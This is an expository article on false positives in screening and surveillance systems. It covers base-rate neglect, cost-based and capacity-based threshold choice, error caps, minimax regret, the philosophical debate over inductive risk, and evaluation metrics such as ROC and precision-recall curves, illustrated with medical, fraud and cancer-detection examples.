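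The exact requirement depends on guesses such as the number of intrusions a day. With 20 intrusions a day, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would be as good as 1 in 100,000 is with two. The requirement also depends on what counts as a case, so a false positive rate is meaningless unless its unit is stated. A rate of 1 in 1,000 per event means 100 false alarms a day at this site, but 1 in 1,000 per user per day would mean one false alarm every 40 days if there were 25 users.

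### Any 15 matches out of 1,000

Some systems produce false positives because small coincidences add up. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that checks each person against 1,000 attributes, such as having been near the scene of a crime or having made a certain kind of payment. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

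This rule is much less strict than it looks, because the system accepts any 15 matches among 1,000 attributes. The probability that an innocent person matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, but there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose the 15, which cancels out nearly all of the improbability.

An innocent person matches λ = 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 attributes on average. If the matches are independent, their number X approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, and the probability of reaching a threshold of m matches is

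P(X ≥ m) = the sum, over j = m, m + 1, …, of e^(−λ) λ^j / j!

For m = 15, the false positive rate is 0.0226%, or about 226 false flags per million innocent people. (The exact calculation gives 216.) By the test above, most flags are wrong unless the system catches at least 226 targets per million people.

The argument is sound so far, and it is a useful warning against multiplying small probabilities together and stopping there. But in the same model, requiring 20 matches instead of 15 cuts the expected number of false flags from 226 per million to about 0.35. This contradicts Pollanen's later conclusion that, beyond a critical scale, no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure.

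The stricter threshold also misses more targets. How many more depends on how many attributes targets match, which the main model leaves out because it treats everyone as innocent. Suppose there are 100 targets per million people, and that their matches also follow a Poisson distribution, with an average of either 20 or 12:

| Matches required | False flags per million | Targets caught, if they average 20 matches | Precision | Targets caught, if they average 12 matches | Precision |
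|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5,453 | 98 | 2% | 54 | 1% |
| 15 | 226 | 90 | 28% | 23 | 9% |
| 18 | 5.4 | 70 | 93% | 6 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.35 | 53 | 99% | 2 | 86% |

If targets average 20 matches, a threshold of 18 catches 70% of them, and its flags are nearly always right. If they average 12, any threshold high enough to make most flags right misses almost every target. Both averages are invented, and which is closer to the truth for real criminals or terrorists is an empirical question that can't be settled with Pollanen's mathematics. In a remark on how the true positive rate might fall as the threshold rises, the paper acknowledges that precision eventually approaches 100%, but calls this mainly of theoretical interest because so few people would be flagged by then. The table shows that this rise in precision can also matter in practice if targets stand out enough.

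Part of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. For most of the paper, a system fails if it is likely to flag even one innocent person in the whole population. With 18 matches required, the system in the table would have a 99.6% chance of doing so, even in the case where 93% of its flags are right.

Pollanen's warning about growing data is better founded. If the system expands from 1,000 attributes to 2,000 and the threshold stays at 15, false flags rise from 226 per million to about 83,000. An agency that keeps adding data therefore has to keep raising the threshold. Doubling it to 30 would cut false flags to 0.25 per million. If the new attributes are as informative as the old ones, so that targets who averaged 20 matches now average 40, the share of targets caught would also rise, from 90% to about 96%. Under the paper's formula, raising the threshold in step with the data also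 rapidly increases the largest population the system could handle, which is an advantage. Pollanen objects that the monitored population would have to grow at an impossible speed, but the formula sets only an upper limit on that population.

The main weakness of such systems may be the assumption that matches are independent. Someone who lives near one crime scene probably lives near several. In an extreme case, the 1,000 attributes might come in 200 bundles of five that always match together. An innocent person would still match five attributes on average, but three matching bundles would be enough to reach the threshold of 15, and false flags would rise from 226 per million to about 80,000. A threshold of 20 would still leave 19,000 per million, and reducing that to about one would require a threshold of 45. Pollanen recognises the problem and roughly estimates that 10,000 neighbouring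 locations in a city might carry only as much information as 64 independent ones.

Pollanen also assumes that different people's matches are independent, and says that any positive dependence would only make false flags more common. But if each person's chance of a false flag stays the same, so does the expected number of false flags. They would come in clusters, for instance after a large public event, and the chance of having at least one would, if anything, be lower.

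The paper has no data from a real surveillance system. As an illustration, Pollanen applied 15 indicators, such as being self-employed or born abroad, to 30,162 American census records and treated everyone as innocent. At a threshold of six matches, 5.9% of people were flagged, compared with 3.7% in the Poisson model, which fits the argument that related attributes add false positives. This is a weak test of a theory about rare coincidences, since nearly half of the people matched "married" alone. It does show how much a threshold can do: raising it from three matches to eight cut the share of people flagged from 41.7% to 0.31%. (The cut was uneven, because some groups match more of the indicators than others.)

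For DNA database searches, by contrast, Pollanen puts the probability that a full profile matches an unrelated innocent person at around one in a trillion. A search of a million profiles should therefore produce about 0.000001 false matches, so a match is strong evidence even though the search covers so many people. This calculation leaves out laboratory mistakes and close relatives, which are much more likely than coincidence to cause a false match.

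### Why people expect a flag to be right

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants a version of the problem. Respondents had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, given a test with a true positive rate of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 people, the test would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is 2%. The median answer was 95%, and at least three-quarters of the respondents said 95% or more.

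Those who answered 95% probably mistook the specificity for the precision, even though the question gave them the base rate. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, attributed it to a mental shortcut in which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits their impression of the case, and largely or entirely ignore how common it is. In one experiment, they described a man who sounded like an engineer. They told some participants that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both sets of participants thought him about equally likely to be an engineer, although the odds should have differed by a factor of more than five. A flagged person looks like a target almost by definition, so the same shortcut makes flags seem far more reliable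 than they are.

Not knowing the base rate is a separate problem. When Morgan and colleagues asked about a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, the median estimate of her chance of having breast cancer was 5% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. The evidence supported 0.2 to 0.3% before and 3 to 9% after. If her chance really had been 5%, a positive mammogram would have raised it to roughly 40 to 60%, so the respondents' updating was not far off, and most of their error came from their starting estimate. About half of them were still in training, but the experienced doctors did little better. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) reports the same kind of mistake among 414 doctors in Istanbul, whose median estimate before testing was 10% when the evidence supported 0.2%.

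The best-known remedy is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of people in a single imagined population. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives an example about heroin users and needle marks. In percentages, 0.01% of people are addicted, and fresh needle marks are found on 100% of addicts and 0.19% of everyone else. In natural frequencies, 10 people in 100,000 are addicted, and all 10 have needle marks, as do 190 of the other 99,990. The counts make it much easier to see that 10 of the 200 people with needle marks, or 5%, are addicted, because they already include the base rate.

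Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage made the method famous in 1995, when 46% of their participants solved such problems with natural frequencies and 16% with percentages. Many later studies have also found a benefit, but success rates have generally been lower. According to Weber and colleagues, a meta-analysis found average success rates of 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. About six times as many people therefore answer correctly with natural frequencies, but about three-quarters still get the problem wrong. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015), a review of this research, calls success even with natural frequencies "rather unimpressive", although the arithmetic is usually a single addition.

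One reason is that many people convert the counts back into percentages. Weber and colleagues gave two problems to 180 students in Regensburg, most of them training to be mathematics teachers, and asked them to write down their calculations. Students solved 36% of the problems set in natural frequencies and 20% of those set in probabilities, but they switched to probabilities in almost half of the natural-frequency problems. On the heroin problem, 61% of those who received counts and kept them got the right answer, compared with 9% of those who converted them. The students chose their own method, so the stronger ones might have been more likely to keep the counts, but the group with the best mathematical training used them no more often than the rest. The benefit was smaller on the other problem, about drunk drivers, where the success rate was 22% with natural frequencies and 19% with probabilities.

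Other experiments have found further limits. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, repeated the comparison with 342 college students and found that the benefit went mainly to those who were good with numbers. In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), the benefit disappeared when participants had to hold a demanding set of letters in memory while reasoning, which suggests it may not help busy staff working through a queue of alerts.

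Pictures and training may help. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2015), an editorial introducing a collection of studies, describes one in which grids showing the counts helped medical patients with poor numeracy the most. Chapman and Liu found the reverse for numbers in text. In another study from the collection, brief training with tree diagrams of natural frequencies made intelligence analysts' probability estimates more consistent with each other. It is safer still for a system's operator to do the calculation for the audience, saying that the system should flag about 10,100 people, of whom about 100 will be targets, instead of announcing that it is "99% accurate".

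## Choosing the threshold from the costs of the two errors

Whether a system is worth having when most of its flags are wrong depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Given a number for each harm, a short calculation gives the best threshold. Finding those numbers is harder, and some philosophers doubt that they exist.

### From two costs to one threshold

Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative. The costs can be in money, hours or years of life, as long as both are in the same unit. Suppose a case has probability p of being a target. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

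(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is to flag when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Expressed as odds, the threshold is C_FP to C_FN. If missing a fraud costs a bank $200 and blocking a legitimate payment costs it $10, the threshold is 10/210, or 4.8%. The bank should then block many payments that are probably legitimate. Elkan makes the same point about large card payments, where a missed fraud is especially expensive.

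The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. People who cannot agree on what a missed cancer costs in pounds may still agree that it is 20 to 50 times as bad as an unnecessary colonoscopy, which puts the threshold between 2.0% and 4.8%.

A threshold of 50% is right only if the two errors are equally costly. It is still the usual default because, as Elkan explains, standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which is a poor goal when targets are rare. In *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, Fraiman and Fraiman (2026) work through an example in which 1% of cases are targets. The targets' scores follow a bell curve, and everyone else's follow a curve with heavier tails. The classifier that makes the fewest errors flags nobody until the centres of the two curves are about 8.7 of the bell curve's standard deviations apart.

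The ratio C_FN/C_FP is also the largest number of extra false positives worth accepting to find one more target. We can therefore start from a threshold and calculate the ratio that would justify it. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the lower threshold adds 13.2 false positives for each extra target found, so it is better than the higher one only if a miss is more than 13.2 times as bad as a false positive. Similarly, England's lower threshold for bowel cancer screening is justified if a missed cancer is at least 55 times as bad as a needless referral, or about 13 times if high-risk polyps count as much as cancers.

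Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, call this reverse engineering. They caution that it reveals the values that would support a threshold, which may not be why anyone chose it. People also set thresholds out of habit or convenience.

### Counting the correct decisions too

The formula so far treats correct decisions as free, which they seldom are. A patient whose illness a doctor catches still has to go through treatment. Let C_TP and C_TN be the costs of a true positive and a true negative, with any benefit entered as a negative cost. Flagging now has an expected cost of p × C_TP + (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving the case alone costs p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_TN. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold

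p* = (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)].

The first bracket is the extra harm of flagging an innocent person, and the second is the extra harm of missing a target. The medical researchers Pauker and Kassirer published the formula in 1975, according to Dominitz and Manski's *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2026). Elkan derived it again for machine learning in 2001.

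Leaving out the costs of correct decisions can change the threshold substantially. Kaivanto and Steel quote 1991 estimates of the costs of testing for lead poisoning: $6,159 for a false negative, $4,361 for a true positive, $168 for a false positive and $63 for a true negative. Detecting a case therefore saves only $1,798, while a false positive costs $105 more than a true negative, so the threshold is 105/(105 + 1,798), or 5.5%. Using only the costs of the two errors would give 2.7% and flag too many people. For an untreatable disease, C_TP is about the same as C_FN, so the threshold approaches 100% and there is little reason to screen.

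Elkan warns that analysts can easily measure the entries of a cost matrix from different baselines. Suppose a bank earns 1 from a good borrower and loses 5 on a bad one. It should refuse anyone with more than a 1/6, or 17%, chance of defaulting. But a careless analyst may count the profit of 1 twice, as a loss when the bank refuses a good borrower and as a gain when it accepts one. This raises the threshold to 2/7, or 29%, so the bank lends to people it should refuse.

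### The best point on the ROC curve

The cost rule also applies to raw scores that are not probabilities, but it takes a different form. Lowering the cutoff slightly raises the true positive rate by a small amount ΔTPR and the false positive rate by ΔFPR. If the base rate is b, the change saves b × ΔTPR × C_FN per person screened and costs (1 − b) × ΔFPR × C_FP. It pays to keep lowering the cutoff until the two are equal, which happens when

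ΔTPR / ΔFPR = [(1 − b) / b] × [C_FP / C_FN].

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. (If correct decisions have costs too, the differences in the two brackets above replace C_FP and C_FN.)

The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) gives a cancer screening example in which early detection adds half a year to a patient's life, so a miss loses 0.5 life-years. A false positive takes away 0.05 life-years, perhaps because many of the people screened have severe lung disease, which makes surgery risky. By the formula, the probability threshold is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%.

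If 10% of those screened have the disease, the best slope is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. On the Council's illustrative curve, this point has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 17%. If only 1% have the disease, the best slope is 99 × 0.1 = 9.9. An ROC curve is normally steepest near its bottom left corner, so the best point moves down towards that corner, to 42% and 1%. The stakes are clearer in life-years lost per 10,000 people:

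| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient cutoff (80% and 17%) | 177 | 94 |
| Strict cutoff (42% and 1%) | 295 | 34 |
| No screening | 500 | 50 |

A clinic that took the lenient cutoff from the first population to the second would do more harm than if it screened nobody.

The probability threshold, by contrast, is the same in both populations. The slope of the ROC curve at a cutoff equals the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at that cutoff, and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds for a case with that score. In the first population, prior odds of 1 to 9 times 0.9 give 1 to 10. In the second, 1 to 99 times 9.9 also give 1 to 10, which is a probability of 9.1%. So when the base rate changes, a threshold on a calibrated probability can stay the same, provided the model's probabilities are corrected for the new base rate. If the threshold is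 on a raw score, the cutoff itself has to change.

For two bell curves of equal width, Kaivanto and Steel give the best cutoff directly. Measured in standard deviations above the average non-target, it is

cutoff = d′/2 + ln(slope)/d′,

where d′ is the distance between the curves and the slope is the one from the cost rule. With d′ = 2, which is close to the Council's curves, the cutoff rises from 0.95 to 2.15 as the prevalence falls from 10% to 1%. Kaivanto and Steel call the base rate a much more powerful lever than the costs. In this formula, though, dividing the odds of disease by ten moves the cutoff exactly as far as making false positives ten times as costly. The base rate dominates in practice when it differs between populations by more than the costs do.

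For tuberculosis, for example, Kaivanto and Steel use a cost ratio of 1 to 400, which a 1971 study got by asking physicians what each outcome was worth, including to their own self-esteem and reputation. This ratio puts the threshold at a 0.25% probability of disease. With a rather weak test (d′ = 1), the best cutoff in the United States, where 0.05% of people had the disease, flags about 2% of the healthy and finds one case in seven. In Romania, where the prevalence was 0.12%, it flags 10% of the healthy and finds 40% of cases. In Lusaka province in Zambia, the prevalence was 0.87%, which is above the threshold, so the default is to flag everyone and the test only serves to clear the people least likely to be ill. The best cutoff there flags 78% of the healthy and finds 96% of cases.

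False positives can therefore outnumber true positives even at the best cutoff. In the Council's example, when the prevalence is 10%, no cutoff on the curve loses fewer life-years than the lenient one, which flags 2,330 of 10,000 people, about two-thirds of them healthy.

A better test can also justify more false positives. If the best slope is 9.9 and d′ is only 1, the best cutoff flags about 0.3% of the healthy and finds under 4% of the sick, because almost any flag would be too unreliable to justify. With d′ = 2, the best cutoff flags 1.6% of the healthy and finds 44% of the sick. The false positive rate falls again with a still better test, to 0.5% at d′ = 4.

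A popular shortcut is to choose the cutoff with the highest Youden index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate and which Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts. This always picks a point where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, which amounts to flagging everyone whose probability is above the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, that is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) compared the Youden cutoff with the cost-based cutoff on coronavirus antibody tests. Under unequal costs, the cost-based cutoff reduced the estimated cost of errors by up to 63%. The reduction depends on the costs assumed, and it is zero when they give a slope of 1.

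### Capping the false positive rate

People often can't agree on the costs. For choosing a threshold without them, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed in the 1930s setting a maximum acceptable rate for one error and then minimizing the rate of the other. A screening system might, for example, cap the false positive rate at 1% and catch as many targets as possible within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best way to do this is to flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratios.

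The cap has the practical advantages of requiring no estimate of the base rate and limiting every innocent person's chance of being flagged to at most 1%. According to *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026), its use has largely been confined to fields such as industrial quality control, where people already know enough to specify a sensible rule.

Capping one error rate does nothing to limit the other. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) capped one error rate at 25% on data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and the other rate came out well above 25%. When two groups' scores overlap that much, no single threshold can keep both errors low.

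Rava and Gang propose using two thresholds and leaving the cases in between undecided, for a person to assess. Their method keeps both error rates among the decided cases below chosen limits with high probability. This holds even if the share of targets later changes, as long as targets look the same as they did before, and so do non-targets. The method leaves as few cases undecided as it can while meeting these limits, but if most cases are still undecided, it saves very little work.

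A fixed cap also implies a cost ratio, which differs between populations. Kaivanto and Steel show this for the 5% significance level used in many scientific fields, which caps the false positive rate. With d′ = 2, the slope of the ROC curve at a 5% false positive rate is 3.63. The cap is then the best choice if a miss is 2.5 times as bad as a false positive at a base rate of 10%, 27 times as bad at 1%, and about 2,750 times as bad at 1 in 10,000. An agency that applies one cap to all its screening programmes therefore values errors very inconsistently, unless its actual cost ratios happen to vary in the same way.

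### Flagging as many as staff can check

Another approach starts from the number of flags that staff can handle. *Partial VOROS* (2025), a paper on judging classifiers for uses such as hospital alerts, defines this limit as a maximum total of true and false positives. Fraiman and Fraiman show that the best rule under such a limit is again to flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratios, until the limit is reached.

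A threshold that flags more people than staff can check can reduce the number of targets found. Suppose staff can check 159 of the 10,000 people in the earlier example. The high threshold flags 159 people, including 60 targets, so staff find all 60. The low threshold flags 585 people, including 90 targets, but if staff check 159 of them at random, they will find about 24 targets. The low threshold has the higher true positive rate, but staff using it find fewer than half as many targets.

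The capacity rule requires only a ranking of cases and the number staff can check, which managers usually know. It doesn't require error costs, a base rate or calibrated probabilities. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) contrasts it with thresholds chosen from predictive measures alone, including the usual cost-based threshold. Those thresholds stay the same however many staff are on duty.

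Capacity has little to do with whether a given case deserves a check. On a quiet day, a threshold set by capacity fills the places with harmless cases, and during an outbreak it turns away people who are probably ill. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out that a hospital's capacity varies with time and setting, so the threshold would have to vary too. Capacity is also partly a choice, because an organisation can hire more people. Where probabilities are available, the organisation can compare the probability of the last case staff reach with the threshold implied by the costs of the two errors. If that threshold is 9% and staff run out of time at 30%, many worthwhile checks are not happening, which is an argument for a bigger budget. If staff get down to 2%, the last checks do more harm than good and staff should stop earlier.

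### Minimising the worst regret

In decision theory, regret is the difference between how well a choice turned out and how well the best choice would have done. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Dominitz and Manski use it mainly for cases in which the costs are known but the probability is not.

In the cancer example, suppose a patient's chance of having the disease could be anywhere from 1% to 25%. If it is 25%, not flagging the patient loses 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0875 life-years compared with flagging. If it is 1%, flagging loses 0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0445 life-years compared with not flagging. Flagging has the smaller worst-case loss, so the rule is to flag. In general, this means flagging when the midpoint of the range, here 13%, is above the usual threshold of 9.1%.

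Using the midpoint of the range avoids assigning a likelihood to each value, but the midpoint depends only on the ends of the range. Someone who knew nothing about the probability would have to use a range from 0 to 100%, with a midpoint of 50%, and would flag everybody if the threshold were below that. This is absurd for a disease that affects one person in a thousand, so even a rough base rate is worth having.

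Choosing a threshold is harder when the costs are disputed. Dominitz and Manski discuss unknown welfare only briefly, but their reasoning extends to it. Suppose both sides accept the probabilities, but one thinks a miss is 5 times as bad as a false flag and the other thinks it is 100 times as bad. Their thresholds are 16.7% and 1.0%. On Dominitz and Manski's scale, the two costs always add up to 1, and minimising the worst regret puts the threshold halfway between, at 8.8%. If the parties instead fix the cost of a false flag at 1 and let the cost of a miss range from 5 to 100, the worst regrets come mainly from the case where a miss costs 100, and the threshold falls to 1.9%. The threshold therefore depends on the scale. In medicine, a standard quality-of-life scale can settle which to use, but no such scale exists for comparing a wrongly detained traveller with a missed attacker.

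Dominitz and Manski also find that using one threshold for everybody can be worse than ignoring the predictions. In one of their calculations, four equally large groups had different error costs, so the right thresholds for them were 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. Even with perfectly correct probabilities, using a single threshold gave a worst-case regret of at least 0.28. Ignoring the predictions and choosing for each group based only on its costs gave 0.20.

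### Do evidence thresholds have to rest on values?

Each of these methods involves a judgement about what matters, even if only in setting a cap or a range. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether deciding that evidence is strong enough always involves such a judgement. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) is the classic argument that it does. Its best-known example compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would demand much stronger evidence for the first because a mistake would be much worse.

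This is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, sets it out in steps:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist gives it a probability and decides that the probability is high enough.
3. Deciding what is high enough presupposes value judgements.
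4. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Richard Jeffrey denied the first premise in 1956, arguing that a scientist's job is to report probabilities and that other people decide what to do about them. A 95% probability that a vaccine contains no live polio virus may be high enough to give it to mice and far too low to give it to children, but the probability is the same in both cases. Rudner had already replied to this objection, saying that reporting a probability of 95% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that assigning a probability is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Heather Douglas, a later defender of the argument, thinks Jeffrey's position leads to an endless regress of probabilities about probabilities, but Henschen thinks such a regress is unlikely.

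Isaac Levi objected that the argument conflates two decisions, what to believe and how to act. He held that only the second needs ethical values, and that a scientist as such has to make only the first. Torsten Wilholt replies that this exaggerates how pure the pursuit of knowledge can be. Douglas and Wilholt add that scientists share responsibility for what people do based on their findings. Henschen concludes that none of these replies defeats Jeffrey or Levi. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's reasoning but defends the conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. The philosopher Robert Hudson objects that arguments for values in science themselves depend on some value-free judgements.

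Most of this disagreement doesn't affect how a screening threshold should be set. A flag is an action, or at least the start of one, so under Levi's distinction setting the threshold requires value judgments. Jeffrey's view likewise implies that the developer supplies probabilities and the operator, who answers for the consequences, sets the threshold. Dominitz and Manski prove that if the prediction model is correct, this arrangement does as well as choosing the model and threshold together, whatever the operator's values are. If the model is wrong, choosing them together can do better, so the developer may need to know the costs of the two errors.

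Values can also enter earlier, when people classify the data from which a probability will be calculated. Douglas's example is a study of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause liver cancer in rats. Pathologists have to say whether each tissue sample is cancerous, and some samples are borderline. Calling all the borderline samples cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous than calling them all harmless. Henschen's answer is that scientists can calculate the result both ways and report the range. That is good practice, but a screening model has to be trained on one set of labels. If the people labelling its training data count every doubtful payment as fraud, the model's probabilities will be higher, and the operator's 5% threshold will flag more payments.

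Kaivanto and Steel accept Rudner's conclusion that choosing a threshold requires value judgments, but argue that it also requires a base rate. Some philosophers have argued that a 5% cap on false positives is too strict when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel reply that this depends on how common true hypotheses are. Even if a miss is ten times as bad, the cap is too lenient (with d′ = 2) once false hypotheses outnumber true ones by more than about 36 to 1.

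### Can wronging an innocent person have a price?

All the cost rules assume that enough benefit to others can outweigh harm to an innocent person. Lawyers in the English tradition even have a customary ratio for weighing the two errors. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and Benjamin Franklin later raised the ten to a hundred.

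If Blackstone's ratio means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or 91%. Franklin's version gives 99%. The Council's cancer example reverses the ten-to-one ratio, so its threshold is 1/11, or 9%.

People also read Blackstone's ratio as a count of errors, requiring that at least ten guilty people go free for each innocent person convicted. This is a different requirement, because the count depends on how many guilty and innocent people come before the court and how clear the evidence is. In the example of 10,000 people, the high threshold misses 40 targets and flags 99 innocent people. With 40 misses, the system could flag at most four innocent people and still meet the required count, a false positive rate of 0.04%. The count is also a poor goal, because a court could meet it by releasing people it knows to be guilty,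 without protecting any innocent defendant.

A more basic objection is that no ratio is acceptable. It can be put like this:

1. Punishing an innocent person wrongs that person, which is worse than merely causing harm.
2. Benefits to other people, however large, cannot justify such a wrong.
3. The cost formula justifies false positives by adding up benefits to other people.
4. Therefore the cost formula cannot set the threshold for punishment.

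The second premise fits Robert Nozick's account of rights as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. Taken strictly, it would prevent courts from convicting anyone, because any court with a threshold below certainty will convict somebody innocent if it hears enough cases. The usual response is that knowingly punishing an innocent person is different from running a fair procedure that sometimes makes mistakes. Ronald Dworkin, who took roughly this view, argued that nobody has a right to the most accurate trial that money could buy, but everyone has a right to procedures that give proper weight to the moral harm of a wrongful conviction, and the same weight for each defendant. This constrains the choice of threshold but still requires a weight, and a large C_FP is one way to express it. The formula cannot represent an absolute right, because an infinite cost would mean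 never flagging anybody.

The first premise is about punishment, but most flags are not punishments. An arrest based on a face recognition alert might violate someone's rights, but a letter offering a colonoscopy, which the recipient can decline, hardly does. So how large C_FP is and how strong the rights objection is both depend on what the operator does to the people flagged.

Another objection is that some kinds of evidence are inadequate however high the probability. In an example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. Any given spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, and civil courts generally decide by what is more likely than not. Yet it seems wrong to make a spectator pay damages on that basis, and it would still seem wrong if only ten people had paid and the probability were 99%, so raising the threshold doesn't help. One reply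 is that all evidence is statistical, and that relying on a witness who is right 99% of the time would hold just as many innocent people liable. Others accept the intuition and explain it by incentives, since spectators who are liable whether or not they bought a ticket have no reason to buy one. The example matters for screening because many scores are based only on how closely a person resembles past targets, not on anything that person has done.

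A cap on the false positive rate is the closest of the rules above to a right, because it limits each innocent person's chance of being flagged regardless of the benefit to others. But with a cap of 1%, a system that screens ten million people could still wrongly flag about 100,000 of them.

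## Measuring the error rates before and after launch

Most rules for setting a threshold depend on the system's error rates, so a wrong estimate of either rate can put the threshold in the wrong place. Developers estimate the rates before launch by running the system on cases whose true status they know. This takes far more data than people expect when targets are rare, and the rates can change once the system is in use.

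### Reading the two curves

An ROC curve has a point for each possible threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The system flags nobody at the bottom left corner and everybody at the top right. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the high threshold is the point (1%, 60%) and the low threshold is (5%, 90%). A useless score gives a straight diagonal line between those two corners, and a better score bends the curve towards the top left.

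The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, as *KIGNet* (2025), a particle physics paper, explains. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate (recall). The two thresholds in the example give the points (60%, 38%) and (90%, 15%). A useless score gives a flat line at the base rate, here 1%. The area under a precision-recall curve is the average precision over all true positive rates.

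Only the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate. If 10 of the 10,000 people were targets instead of 100, the ROC curve would be the same, but precision would fall from 38% to 6% at the high threshold and from 15% to 2% at the low one.

A screening system can have a large area under the ROC curve and still be unusable. Suppose a system catches no targets until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and then catches every one. The area is 0.99, which looks nearly perfect. But if one person in 10,000 is a target, no threshold gives a precision above 1%. When targets are this rare, the useful thresholds are all at the far left of the curve, and false positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of its width. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) and *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) both point out this weakness.

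### A competition with rare cancers

The RARE25 challenge, a 2025 competition in detecting early cancer of the gullet, had this problem with real images. It concerned people with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Doctors regularly examine these patients with a camera, and well under 1% of them develop cancer each year. According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, the organisers released 3,095 training images, 158 of which showed cancer or abnormal growth that can precede it. They kept back 23,176 normal and 3,232 abnormal images for testing. Eleven teams from seven countries submitted final entries.

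Abnormal images made up 12% of the test set, far more than the organisers expected in practice, so they also scored each entry on 1,000 resampled versions that kept all the normal images and included one abnormal image for every 100 normal ones. The main measure was precision at the threshold where the software finds 90% of the abnormal images.

The winning entry, from the German Cancer Research Center, combined 40 models and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. At a true positive rate of 90%, its precision was 32% on the full test set but only 3.5% with the realistic mix, and no team reached 4%. The winner's error rates were about the same in both cases, since both precision figures imply that it flagged about a quarter of the normal images.

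The software may still be useful at some thresholds. With the realistic mix, the runner-up from the University of Tokyo had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.53, so its precision averaged 53% over all true positive rates. All the teams found the obvious growths, and most of the false alarms came from lowering the threshold far enough to catch the faintest ones. A clinic willing to miss more of the faintest growths could set a higher threshold and get much higher precision.

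Some teams' own tests had overestimated their models' performance. The Tokyo team measured an average ROC area of 0.946 on held-back parts of the training data, but only 0.771 on a separate set of images. The team had split its 158 abnormal images five ways, so each internal test contained only about 32 of them. The separate images also came from more hospitals. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* recommends testing a model on independent data from the population in which it will be used.

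### Net benefit at a chosen threshold

The area under either curve averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. Net benefit measures performance at one threshold, and weighs the two errors by the costs that the threshold implies. For a system that screens N people and flags everyone whose probability is at least p*,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p*/(1 − p*).

The last factor is how harmful a false positive is relative to a miss, so net benefit is the number of true positives per person screened, minus a deduction for false positives. Flagging nobody gives a net benefit of zero, so a system with a negative net benefit is worse than having no system.

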